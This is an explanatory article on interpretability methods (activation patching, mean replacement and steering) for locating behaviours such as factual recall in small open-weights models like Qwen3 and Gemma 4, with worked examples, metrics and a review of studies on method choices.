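# Activation patching, steering and mean replacement as tools for locating a behaviour in small open-weights language models

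## What does it mean to locate a behaviour inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Locating a behaviour in such a model means finding out which layers, and which components within them, produce the behaviour, and at which words of the prompt. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Three common methods are activation patching, mean replacement and steering. Each changes something inside the network while it runs, and the researcher measures the effect on the output.

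*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A model that has learned where the landmarks are completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Somewhere between input and output, the network maps the name of the landmark to the name of its city.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

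Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in the terms that interpretability researchers now commonly use. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each attention block and each MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

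$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

An MLP processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Most software computes all the heads of a layer in one matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running each head separately and summing the outputs, so it makes sense to intervene on a single head.

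After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the prediction depends on the residual stream at the last token, "in", but the landmark's name appears a few tokens earlier. Some attention heads have to move the name, or something the network has derived from it, to the last token. The behaviour is therefore probably located at several points along a path through the network.

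An activation is any intermediate value that the network computes for a particular prompt, such as the residual stream after layer 10 at "Tower" or the output of one head at "in". Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt. A site is a layer, head, MLP or neuron, at one token position or all of them, where a researcher can intervene on an activation.

Researchers intervene using a hook, a short function that the software calls whenever the computation reaches a chosen site. The hook receives the activation at that site and can either save a copy without changing the run or return a different value. If it returns a different value, the rest of the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) continues from that value. The weights on disk don't change, and removing the hook restores the original model.

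### Why reading an activation is not enough

One way to look for a behaviour is to train a probe to detect the information it depends on. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that takes the activation at a site and predicts, for example, which city the landmark is in. If the probe does well on new prompts, the information is readable at that site, but the model may not use it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a language model gave wrong answers even though the right ones were often present in its last layer, just before the output. The experimenters selected trials on which the model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at that layer. In one setting the probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing.

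*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of models at different stages of training, suggests why a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to choose an answer. A probe can learn whichever direction in the activation separates the answers, but the model's output step compares two answers along one fixed direction, the difference between their rows in the output matrix. Information that lies along some other direction is available to the probe but has no effect on the choice. Probes can also mislead because a flexible enough classifier can partly learn the task by itself. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, points to control tasks, which separate what the probe can learn from what the activation contains.

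Interventions also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports many task variables that a linear probe could decode from networks solving Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Removing the directions the probes had found often changed performance little, or about as much as removing random directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but swapping those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little, but swapping the activations flipped the prediction.

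Neither study used language models, so the effect may differ in size there, but the logical point still applies. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to rank candidate sites, which an intervention must then confirm.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Interventions usually use a pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ only in the detail that determines the behaviour. Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is clean and the Colosseum prompt is corrupted.

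Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on causal localisation, recommends that paired prompts differ only in the target variable and keep the same sentence structure and length. "France" pairs well with "Germany" but badly with "The United States of America". Length, measured in tokens, matters because the intervention copies activations position by position. The model's tokenizer may split two landmark names that look equally long into different numbers of tokens, in which case the experimenter has to choose another pair or align the positions by hand.

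It also helps to check that the model shows the behaviour at all, because there is no recall to locate when a model cannot recall the fact. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, averaged only 49% accuracy on the 145 pairs of factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda assembled.

For behaviours that come down to one token, the standard measure is the logit difference:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

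The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 3 means that "Paris" is about 20 times as probable as "Rome", zero means that they are equally probable, and a negative value means that "Rome" is more probable. The difference can reveal shifts too small to change which token is most probable, and it stays the same when both logits rise or fall by the same amount.

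Raw logit differences vary a lot between prompts and models, so researchers rescale them. Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that an intervention closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{intervened}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of +5 and the corrupted run gives −4. An intervention on the corrupted run that raises the difference to +0.5 has closed 4.5 points of the 9-point gap, a recovery of 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the intervention left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Recovery can also be negative, if the intervention pushed the model further towards "Rome", or above 1, if it raised the difference past the clean result. If the intervention starts from the clean run instead, 1 means it did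 no damage and 0 means it reduced the difference to the corrupted result.

If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts of a pair, the denominator of the recovery formula is close to zero and the recovery for that pair can be very large. Averaging the numerator and the denominator separately over all pairs before dividing is safer than averaging the individual ratios.

Many behaviours, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or answering in French, only show over a sentence or more. Researchers then measure the share of outputs that show the behaviour, using a fixed rule, a person or another model to classify each output. The recovery formula also works with shares. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, an intervention that makes it refuse 50 of the harmless ones has a recovery of 0.5. But a share is a coarser measure because each output either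 counts or doesn't, so an intervention that brings many outputs close to changing but changes none has a recovery of zero.

### Three interventions, three meanings of "where"

Zhang and colleagues define the causal effect of a site as the change in an output measure when the activation there is set to a new value. Activation patching, mean replacement and steering all fit this definition, and differ in the value they set.

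Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the example, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one site with its value from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Mean replacement overwrites an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, such as sentences about different landmarks. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt with one head's output replaced by its average and checks how much the lead of "Paris" shrinks.

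Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation rather than replacing it. The researcher might subtract the average activation on prompts about Rome from the average on prompts about Paris, add the result while the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and check whether the model now answers "Paris".

Activation patching, steering and mean replacement are better thought of as ways to answer three different questions, even though people use the word "where" to ask all of them.

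*Where does the network carry the deciding information?* Answering this means finding the sites where the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum is present in a form that the rest of the network uses. Activation patching fits this question best, because everything the two prompts have in common stays the same. Some positive results are guaranteed. In a standard transformer, copying the embeddings of the landmark's tokens into the bottom of the network turns the corrupted run into the clean one, and copying the stream at the final token after the last layer must produce "Paris". The informative results lie between these two points and show where the information moves from the landmark's tokens to the final token.

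Mean replacement tests whether a behaviour needs a given part of the model. A part can be necessary without carrying any information about Paris. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task, so removing it would damage the answer about the Eiffel Tower along with almost everything else. A part can also carry information about Paris without being necessary. If two heads each bring the city to the last token, the model may still answer correctly with either one removed.

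Steering shows where someone can change the output. A vector added at some layer may change "Rome" to "Paris" because later layers respond to it, even if the network does not normally determine the answer at that layer. According to the Northeastern course page, steering demonstrates that a behaviour can change, but not which components are responsible for it.

A claim such as "factual recall happens in layer 15" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which question it answers. Someone who only wants to alter the model's output may need to know only where a change works. Explaining how the model normally produces "Paris" requires answering the other two questions.

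### Small open-weights models in late 2026

All three interventions need access to the model's activations while it runs. A company that offers a model only through an online interface typically returns text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, but doesn't give users access to the activations. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weights model and run the model on their own machine, where they can access the activations at every site.

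"Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The largest open models are far bigger, with DeepSeek V4 Pro listed at 1.6 trillion in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). But small models have improved a great deal, so they have more behaviour worth locating than they used to. According to the same report, Gemma 4 E2B, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 of the previous generation.

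The main current families of small open-weights models are Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4. The layer and head counts for Qwen3 come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) has a table covering two of the Qwen3.5 models and several older ones. Most of the remaining figures come from Qwen's and Google DeepMind's model cards and from FriendliAI's copy of Qwen's card.

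| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Heads per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 28 | 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 28 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 36 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 36 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9 | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 | 32 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 effective, 5.1 in all | 35 | 8 (unconfirmed) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 effective, 8 in all | 42 | 8 (unconfirmed) |
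| Llama 3.1 8B (older) | 8.0 | 32 | 32 |
| OLMo 2 7B (older) | 7.3 | 32 | 32 |

The head counts are for query heads, each of which produces its own output. Google DeepMind's model card gives no head count for Gemma 4, so the figure of 8 comes from ApX, a third-party catalogue with some doubtful entries. For anyone planning to test every head, the configuration file that comes with the weights is a safer source.

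Qwen3 is the simplest of the current families to work with, because every layer has ordinary attention. Qwen3-1.7B has 448 heads to test (28 layers of 16), and Qwen3-8B has 1,152. In Qwen3.5-9B, only every fourth layer has ordinary attention, which makes 8 of the 32. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens instead of attending to each one. The residual stream works the same way in both families, but code written for ordinary heads covers only those 8 layers of Qwen3.5-9B.

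Gemma 4's small models differ from the standard design in two ways that could distort a patching result. First, every layer has its own small embedding of each token, so the identity of "Colosseum" enters again at each layer, even after the residual stream has been overwritten. Second, in 20 of the 35 layers in E2B (18 of 42 in E4B), attention reads earlier tokens through stored values that an earlier layer computed. Overwriting the stream at the landmark's position in one of these layers comes too late to change what the final token receives through that layer's attention. A null result there may reflect the architecture rather than how the model recalls facts.

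A newer generation of models has just started to appear. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of that model's weights in early December. The model has 35 billion parameters in total, well above the size range considered here.

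## How does activation patching find the site, and how far does the answer depend on the settings?

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. With the Eiffel Tower prompt as the clean prompt and the Colosseum prompt as the corrupted one, they go as follows:

1. *Clean run.* The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations at every site of interest. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is +5.
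2. *Corrupted run.* The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt without interfering and records its logit difference, say −4.
3. *Patched run.* The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again. At the chosen site, a hook swaps in the value saved from the clean run.

Every site uses the same clean and corrupted runs, so testing another site takes one more patched run. A sweep repeats the patched run at every layer and position, or for every head or MLP, and compares the recoveries. For a seven-token prompt in Qwen3-1.7B, a sweep takes 196 patched runs for the residual stream (28 layers times 7 positions) and another 448 for the heads, if each patch covers a head's output at all positions. Gradient methods can approximate a sweep with far fewer runs.

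The invented figures below show what a sweep of the residual stream might give at three layers of a 28-layer model. Each recovery is a share of the 9-point gap between the two unpatched runs.

| Patch after layer | Landmark's tokens: logit difference | Recovery | Final token: logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4.8 | 0.98 | −3.8 | 0.02 |
| 15 | +1.4 | 0.60 | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| 25 | −3.9 | 0.01 | +4.9 | 0.99 |

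After layer 5, the information that determines the answer is still at the landmark's tokens. After layer 25, it has reached the final token, and changing the landmark's tokens no longer affects the answer. Layer 15 is partway through this transfer. The two recoveries there add up to 1.1, and the sum can exceed 1 because both positions can hold usable copies of the same information and later layers don't respond linearly.

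Sweeps on real models often find the effect at the changed tokens until the late layers, then at the final positions. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) gave models a list of search results containing the function they had to find, then corrupted the prompt by replacing that function's line with a distractor of equal token length. In Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, patching the positions of the changed line restored a median of 0.85 to 0.98 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs through the first three quarters of the layers. In the last quarter, patching the final positions restored 0.90 to 0.92.

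### Where information travels and where the model computes it

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, they copied in the residual stream from a prompt whose number fell on the other side of 5. Patching at the number flipped the answer 83% of the time at layer 14 and 75% at layer 15, but had no effect by layer 20. Patching at the last token flipped essentially every answer at layers 21 and 22.

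Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the model first compares the number with 5 at the number's position and later moves the result to the last token. The evidence for the move is good, but the evidence for where the comparison takes place is weaker. The two prompts differ only in that digit, so copying its embedding at the bottom of the network, before the model has compared anything, would also flip the answer.

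Patching the whole residual stream at a position replaces the entire sum that has built up there, from the embedding onwards. High recovery at layer 15 therefore means that the deciding information is present at that position by layer 15, but it doesn't show which layer put it there. Recovery stays high at every layer until the information has moved to another position, so the informative part of the sweep is where recovery rises or falls.

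Patching a single head or MLP replaces one term of the residual stream's sum and leaves the others at their corrupted values. This comes closer to showing where the model computes something, because it tests only what that component adds. If recovery at the final token jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 between two neighbouring layers, patching the heads and the MLP in between can show which of them caused the jump. It makes sense to sweep the residual stream first and then test components where recovery changes.

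A head that restores the answer when patched may only be passing on what an earlier layer computed. Its saved output comes from the clean run, where all earlier components had clean inputs, so patching it in can restore the answer even while an essential earlier component stays corrupted. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as finding where signals become causally effective, which includes sites that only route or combine them.

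Head patches also tend to give smaller effects, and sometimes no head stands out. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, residual-stream patches showed information moving from the word and the letter to later tokens from the middle layers onwards. But no attention layer had a strong or consistent effect, and the mild effects, each under 5%, were scattered across many layers. So patching can trace the route of information fairly well without identifying a particular component responsible for moving it.

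### Restoring the answer and breaking it

The procedure so far restores a clean value in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether restoring a site is sufficient to bring the answer back. Researchers can also insert a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the clean value at that site is necessary for keeping the answer. They call this noising, even when it involves no random noise.

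"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything the two prompts share. When patching a head changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the rest of the network still supplies the information that the sentence calls for a city.

The two directions of patching can give opposite results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, explains this with logic gates. If two heads deliver information about the landmark to the final token, both might be needed (AND), either might be enough (OR), or their effects might add up.

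| How the heads combine | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | No effect, so the test misses both | Answer breaks, so the test finds both |
| Either is enough (OR) | Answer returns, so the test finds both | No effect, so the test misses both |
| Effects add up | Partial recovery | Partial damage |

In the AND case, restoring one head doesn't recover the behaviour because the other is still corrupted. In the OR case, corrupting one head doesn't remove the behaviour because the other still has its clean value. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, AND structures can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads back each other up.

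A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has tried the other. Even null results in both directions don't rule a component out. If any two of three heads are enough to produce the behaviour, patching one head at a time has no effect in either direction, and the researcher can find them only by patching them in groups.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proved the AND and OR results for simple gates and used them to classify connections between components in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections twice, once by breaking and once by restoring. They labelled a connection AND if only breaking found it, OR if only restoring found it, and additive if both did.

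To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. With additive connections, removing two was clearly worse than removing one. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

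The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections; otherwise, additive connections get mislabelled as AND or OR. Combining the directions gave a more complete list of components, but those components reproduced the model's output about as well as the ones found by breaking alone. Chen and colleagues call the contribution largely theoretical. They also found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections, so the biggest effects will probably show up whichever direction is used. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) keeps the same gate argument and also combines the two searches.

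Patching in both directions is practical for ordinary experiments, since it only doubles the number of patched runs. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which could either answer a question or take a score penalty to consult an expert. They copied activations between versions of a prompt that differed in the penalty or the wording, and subtracted the effect of a random perturbation of equal size. In 18 of 36 comparisons, the patches in both directions significantly shifted the decision as predicted.

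### What Zhang and Nanda learned about the settings

A researcher also has to decide how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the output and how many layers to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda compared these choices in 2023, mostly in GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 small. They patched only in the restoring direction.

**Corrupting the prompt.** The Colosseum prompt is a token swap, which replaces the landmark with another of the same kind and token length. The other common method keeps the Eiffel Tower prompt and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the landmark's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching second prompt. Meng and colleagues used noise in 2022 to argue that factual recall happens in the early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

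Zhang and Nanda repeated this experiment in GPT-2 XL with their 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token swaps. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps gave the more concentrated result.

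Zhang and Nanda then tested the indirect-object task, using 500 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already mapped the attention heads involved, so the results could be compared with that map. For the swap, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. For the noise version, they added the noise to that same "John". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

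The two corruption methods picked out different sets of heads. Under noise, some of the measures marked one early head as harmful, although earlier evidence showed that it helps with the task. Closer inspection suggested that noise disrupts how the network normally works, as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the pattern was the same but with the names reversed. Under noise, these heads split their attention between the names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other.

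Restoring a group of heads that the copying heads depend on gave a recovery of 1.04 after a token swap, but only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend using token swaps, and noise only where no suitable swap exists.

The result also depended on which tokens were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. The heads had the same roles in both cases, but the two corruptions removed different information, so the patches traced different information through the model.

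The main alternative to scoring the output by logit difference is to use the probability of the correct answer, and the choice between them can change which positions appear to matter. Using token swaps in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The evidence that recall happens specifically at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when probability is the measure.

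Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted indirect-object prompts, the original answer had a probability of about 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. One head known to be harmful scored −0.022, so it was detected with the logit difference but not with probability. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and neither known harmful head was detected with probability.

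The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that breaks the computation can push both logits to about the same value. In the Eiffel Tower example, that would move the logit difference from −4 to 0, a recovery of 0.44, even though the patch had not restored the computation that produces "Paris". Checking the two logits separately shows whether the one for "Paris" rose or the one for "Rome" merely fell.

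Sliding-window patching patches a group of neighbouring layers together and assigns the result to the middle one. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and used probability to measure the effect. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Patching single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

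Patching a window of layers together may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. Either way, the result applies only to the window as a whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

Patching more components doesn't always restore more of the behaviour. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched all the heads in the twelve layers where the model settles on its answer word, and recovered 0.09. Patching a group of ten heads chosen from the same layers recovered 0.58. Presumably some of the remaining heads have the opposite effect.

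### What later work kept and what it changed

Matched prompts and a rescaled logit difference have remained useful, and both appear in the 2026 studies by Bellam, Thavarasa and Sukumar and by Datta and colleagues. Later researchers have mostly added checks on which prompts to include and on what a successful patch means.

Thavarasa and Sukumar analysed only models that followed the rule at least 85% of the time, and only items for which the model answered every version of the prompt correctly. They counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that only disrupt the computation. As a control, they patched in the state from an unrelated prompt with the same answer, which flipped only about 4% of answers.

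Their most useful change was to vary how the second prompt differed from the first. One version changed the number to one that was not greater than 5. Another kept the number but swapped the rule, so that numbers greater than 5 called for "cat". The correct answer to both was "cat". At layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, copying the last token's state from the changed-number prompt into the first prompt flipped every answer, while copying it from the swapped-rule prompt flipped none. At layer 23, copying from the swapped-rule prompt flipped 99% of answers.

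So up to layer 22 the last token carries whether the number passes the test, and from layer 23 it carries the word to output. A third version shows this most clearly. It changed both the number and the rule, so its right answer was "dog", the same as for the original prompt. Copying its state into the original prompt at layers 20 to 22 still changed the answer to "cat" at least 97% of the time. The copied state carried "the test failed", and the original rule turned that into "cat". A sweep that only changed the number couldn't have separated the two stages. (Patching a single direction within the stream, instead of the whole vector, has its own risk of producing misleading results.)

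Datta and colleagues also used several corruptions, changing the word, the letter or both. They kept only pairs in which the clean prompt favoured the right count and the gap between the two runs exceeded 0.5. Such a filter avoids dividing by a number close to zero. But the models got only about a third of the counts right, no better than guessing, and the Qwen models nearly always answered "1". Many of the surviving Qwen pairs may be ones where "1" happened to be correct, in which case the patches trace a habit of answering "1" rather than counting.

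Datta and colleagues' averages also deserve some caution, because they weighted each score by its own size when combining scores across templates and positions. They did this so that values near zero wouldn't dilute strong ones. If a component scores 0.5 once and 0 nine times, its ordinary average is 0.05, but its weighted average is 0.5. The weighting makes rare effects easier to find, but it also makes typical effects harder to judge, especially since patching scores already vary a lot between prompts.

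The logit difference works less well when there is no obvious rival token. *Translation Heads* (2026) instead measures the change in log probability for every head in models including Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, with separate corruptions for the translation task and the language. Log probability is easier to use with open-ended text, but it barely changes once the right token's probability is close to 1, and it can't distinguish a head that raises the probability of the right answer alone from one that does so for every plausible answer. For instruction following, *Weight Patching* notes that changing the instruction may also change what the task means, in which case the two prompts differ in more than one respect.

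### Traps in current small models

If a landmark's name takes one more token in one prompt than in the other, every later position is off by one, and the software may copy the wrong activations without reporting an error. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares the two prompts token by token and drops any pair whose lengths differ. It also limits patching to replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or adding distracting text changes the token count.

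Patching only the final token avoids most of the difficulty of matching token positions between the two prompts, since the final token has the same role in both. But it shows only the layer at which the information reaches that token, not where it came from.

Patching all the changed positions before the first layer normally guarantees a recovery of 1, and replacing an activation with itself must change nothing, so both are good tests of the code. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B should fail the first test even if the code is right, because their per-layer embeddings bring "Colosseum" back in at every layer after the patch.

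Before the main patching experiment, Bellam set minimum requirements for the gap between the clean and corrupted runs and for the agreement between actual patches and their gradient approximations. All three Qwen3 models passed and both Gemma models failed. Bellam attributes the Gemma failures to the per-layer embeddings.

Replacing the per-layer embeddings along with the stream should make the patch complete. A researcher can instead patch only at positions where both prompts have the same token, such as "in", because the per-layer embeddings there are identical.

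A layer normally computes its keys and values from the current residual stream, but Gemma 4's later layers reuse stored ones. You and colleagues point out that in E4B, from layer 23 onwards (counting from 0), no later computation reads the stream at any position except the final one.

The cut-off comes even earlier in E2B. *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026) reports that layer 14 computes one set, which layers 14, 19, 24, 29 and 34 all read. This spacing matches the pattern in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, where four layers that attend only to nearby tokens alternate with one that attends to the whole text.

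This makes a sweep easy to misread. In E2B, recovery at the landmark's tokens must drop to zero by the middle of the network, which looks exactly like the handover in the three-layer example above. But the final token may not pick up the information until layer 29, from keys and values that layer 14 stored. The researcher has to patch the final token to find out when the information arrives, and has to replace the stored keys and values to test what the landmark's tokens contribute in the later layers.

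## What does replacing an activation by its mean show?

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second prompt. Removing a component also requires a replacement value, because a transformer has no "off" setting. If a hook deletes a head's output, the residual stream still receives a value in its place, even if it's a vector of zeros, and later layers process it like any other output.

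Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices. Write $a(x)$ for the activation at a site on prompt $x$, and $\tilde a$ for the value that the hook puts there instead:

$$\text{zero: } \tilde a = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } \tilde a = \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) \qquad \text{resample: } \tilde a = a(x')$$

$$\text{optimal: } \tilde a = \arg\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(M(x_i)\,\|\,M(x_i; v)\big)$$

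Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the prompts in the reference set, and $x'$ is one of them, drawn at random. $M(x)$ is the model's output distribution, and $M(x; v)$ is its output distribution with the site set to $v$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. None of the four values depends on the prompt under test.

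### What the mean keeps

Any activation splits into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies:

$$a(x) = \mu + \big(a(x) - \mu\big)$$

Zero replacement removes both parts. Mean replacement keeps $\mu$ and removes only the variation.

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and 1 point on the Colosseum prompt. The head favours "Paris" for both landmarks, perhaps because "Paris" is the more common word, but favours it more when the landmark is in Paris. Its mean contribution over an equal mix of the two prompts is 2. Ignoring any resulting change in later layers' outputs, these invented figures give the following logit differences.

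| Value used for the head | Eiffel Tower prompt | Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +5 | −4 |
| Zero | +2 | −5 |
| Mean | +4 | −3 |
| Resample | +5 or +3 | −4 or −2 |

With zeros, "Paris" loses three points and "Rome" gains one, so the head looks very important for "Paris" and slightly harmful for "Rome". With the mean, each right answer loses one point, which is what the head contributes to telling the two landmarks apart. Averaged over the two prompts, zeros also lower the right answer by one point. Testing both prompts of every pair therefore removes much of the disagreement between the two methods, as long as the later layers respond linearly.

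Resampling, which replaces an activation with a randomly drawn one, gives the same average here as replacing it with the mean, but with more noise. On average, the squared distance from the original activation to a randomly drawn one is twice the squared distance to the mean.

Li and Janson show that if the rest of the network is linear in the activation, the mean is the constant that keeps the output closest to the original in squared error. Real networks aren't linear, and the average of several normal activations may be a value that the later layers don't normally receive.

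A replacement can do damage by removing information about the prompt, which Li and Janson call deletion, or by inserting wrong or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and is always certain of its answer. Without the component's information, the best it could do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, a divergence of about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

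Optimal replacement reduces spoofing as much as any constant can. On the prompts used to choose the constant, it never does more damage than zero, mean or resample replacement. Zero and mean replacement also use constants, and the damage from resample replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

Li and Janson measured the damage for all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They also patched in values from matched prompts with different, randomly chosen names, and compared the component rankings from each method.

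| Replacement | Average damage (KL) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |

A sweep is meant to rank components, and mean and resample replacement did this about equally well, while zero replacement was clearly worse. The absolute size of the damage is harder to interpret. For the median component, replacement by the optimal constant did only a third as much damage as replacement by the mean, so most of the damage from mean replacement there came from spoofing rather than lost information.

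Even so, optimal replacement isn't the obvious default. The experimenter has to find the constant for every component by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Li and Janson also note that the fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. With only one hundred prompts, the constant could also overfit. If a head's output has 128 numbers and the prompt has seven tokens, the procedure fits 896 numbers, so the experimenter needs separate prompts for testing.

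### Which prompts, which positions and how many

The reference set determines what counts as the constant part. If it contains only landmarks in Paris, the mean for the example head is 3, and replacing the head's output on the Eiffel Tower prompt changes nothing. With 90 Paris prompts and 10 Rome prompts, the mean is 2.8, so the Eiffel Tower prompt loses 0.2 points and the Colosseum prompt loses 1.8. With a balanced set, each prompt loses 1 point.

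Using general web text as the reference set would test a broader range of what the head does. The head may do something useful in every sentence about a landmark, such as signalling that a city comes next. A mean over web text probably removes that contribution, which a mean over landmark sentences preserves. To find what makes the model answer Paris rather than Rome, it makes sense to use sentences with the same template and an equal mix of answers.

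Smaller differences between reference sets may not matter much. Li and Janson also took the mean over the prompts with random names, and the average damage was 0.0412 instead of 0.0405.

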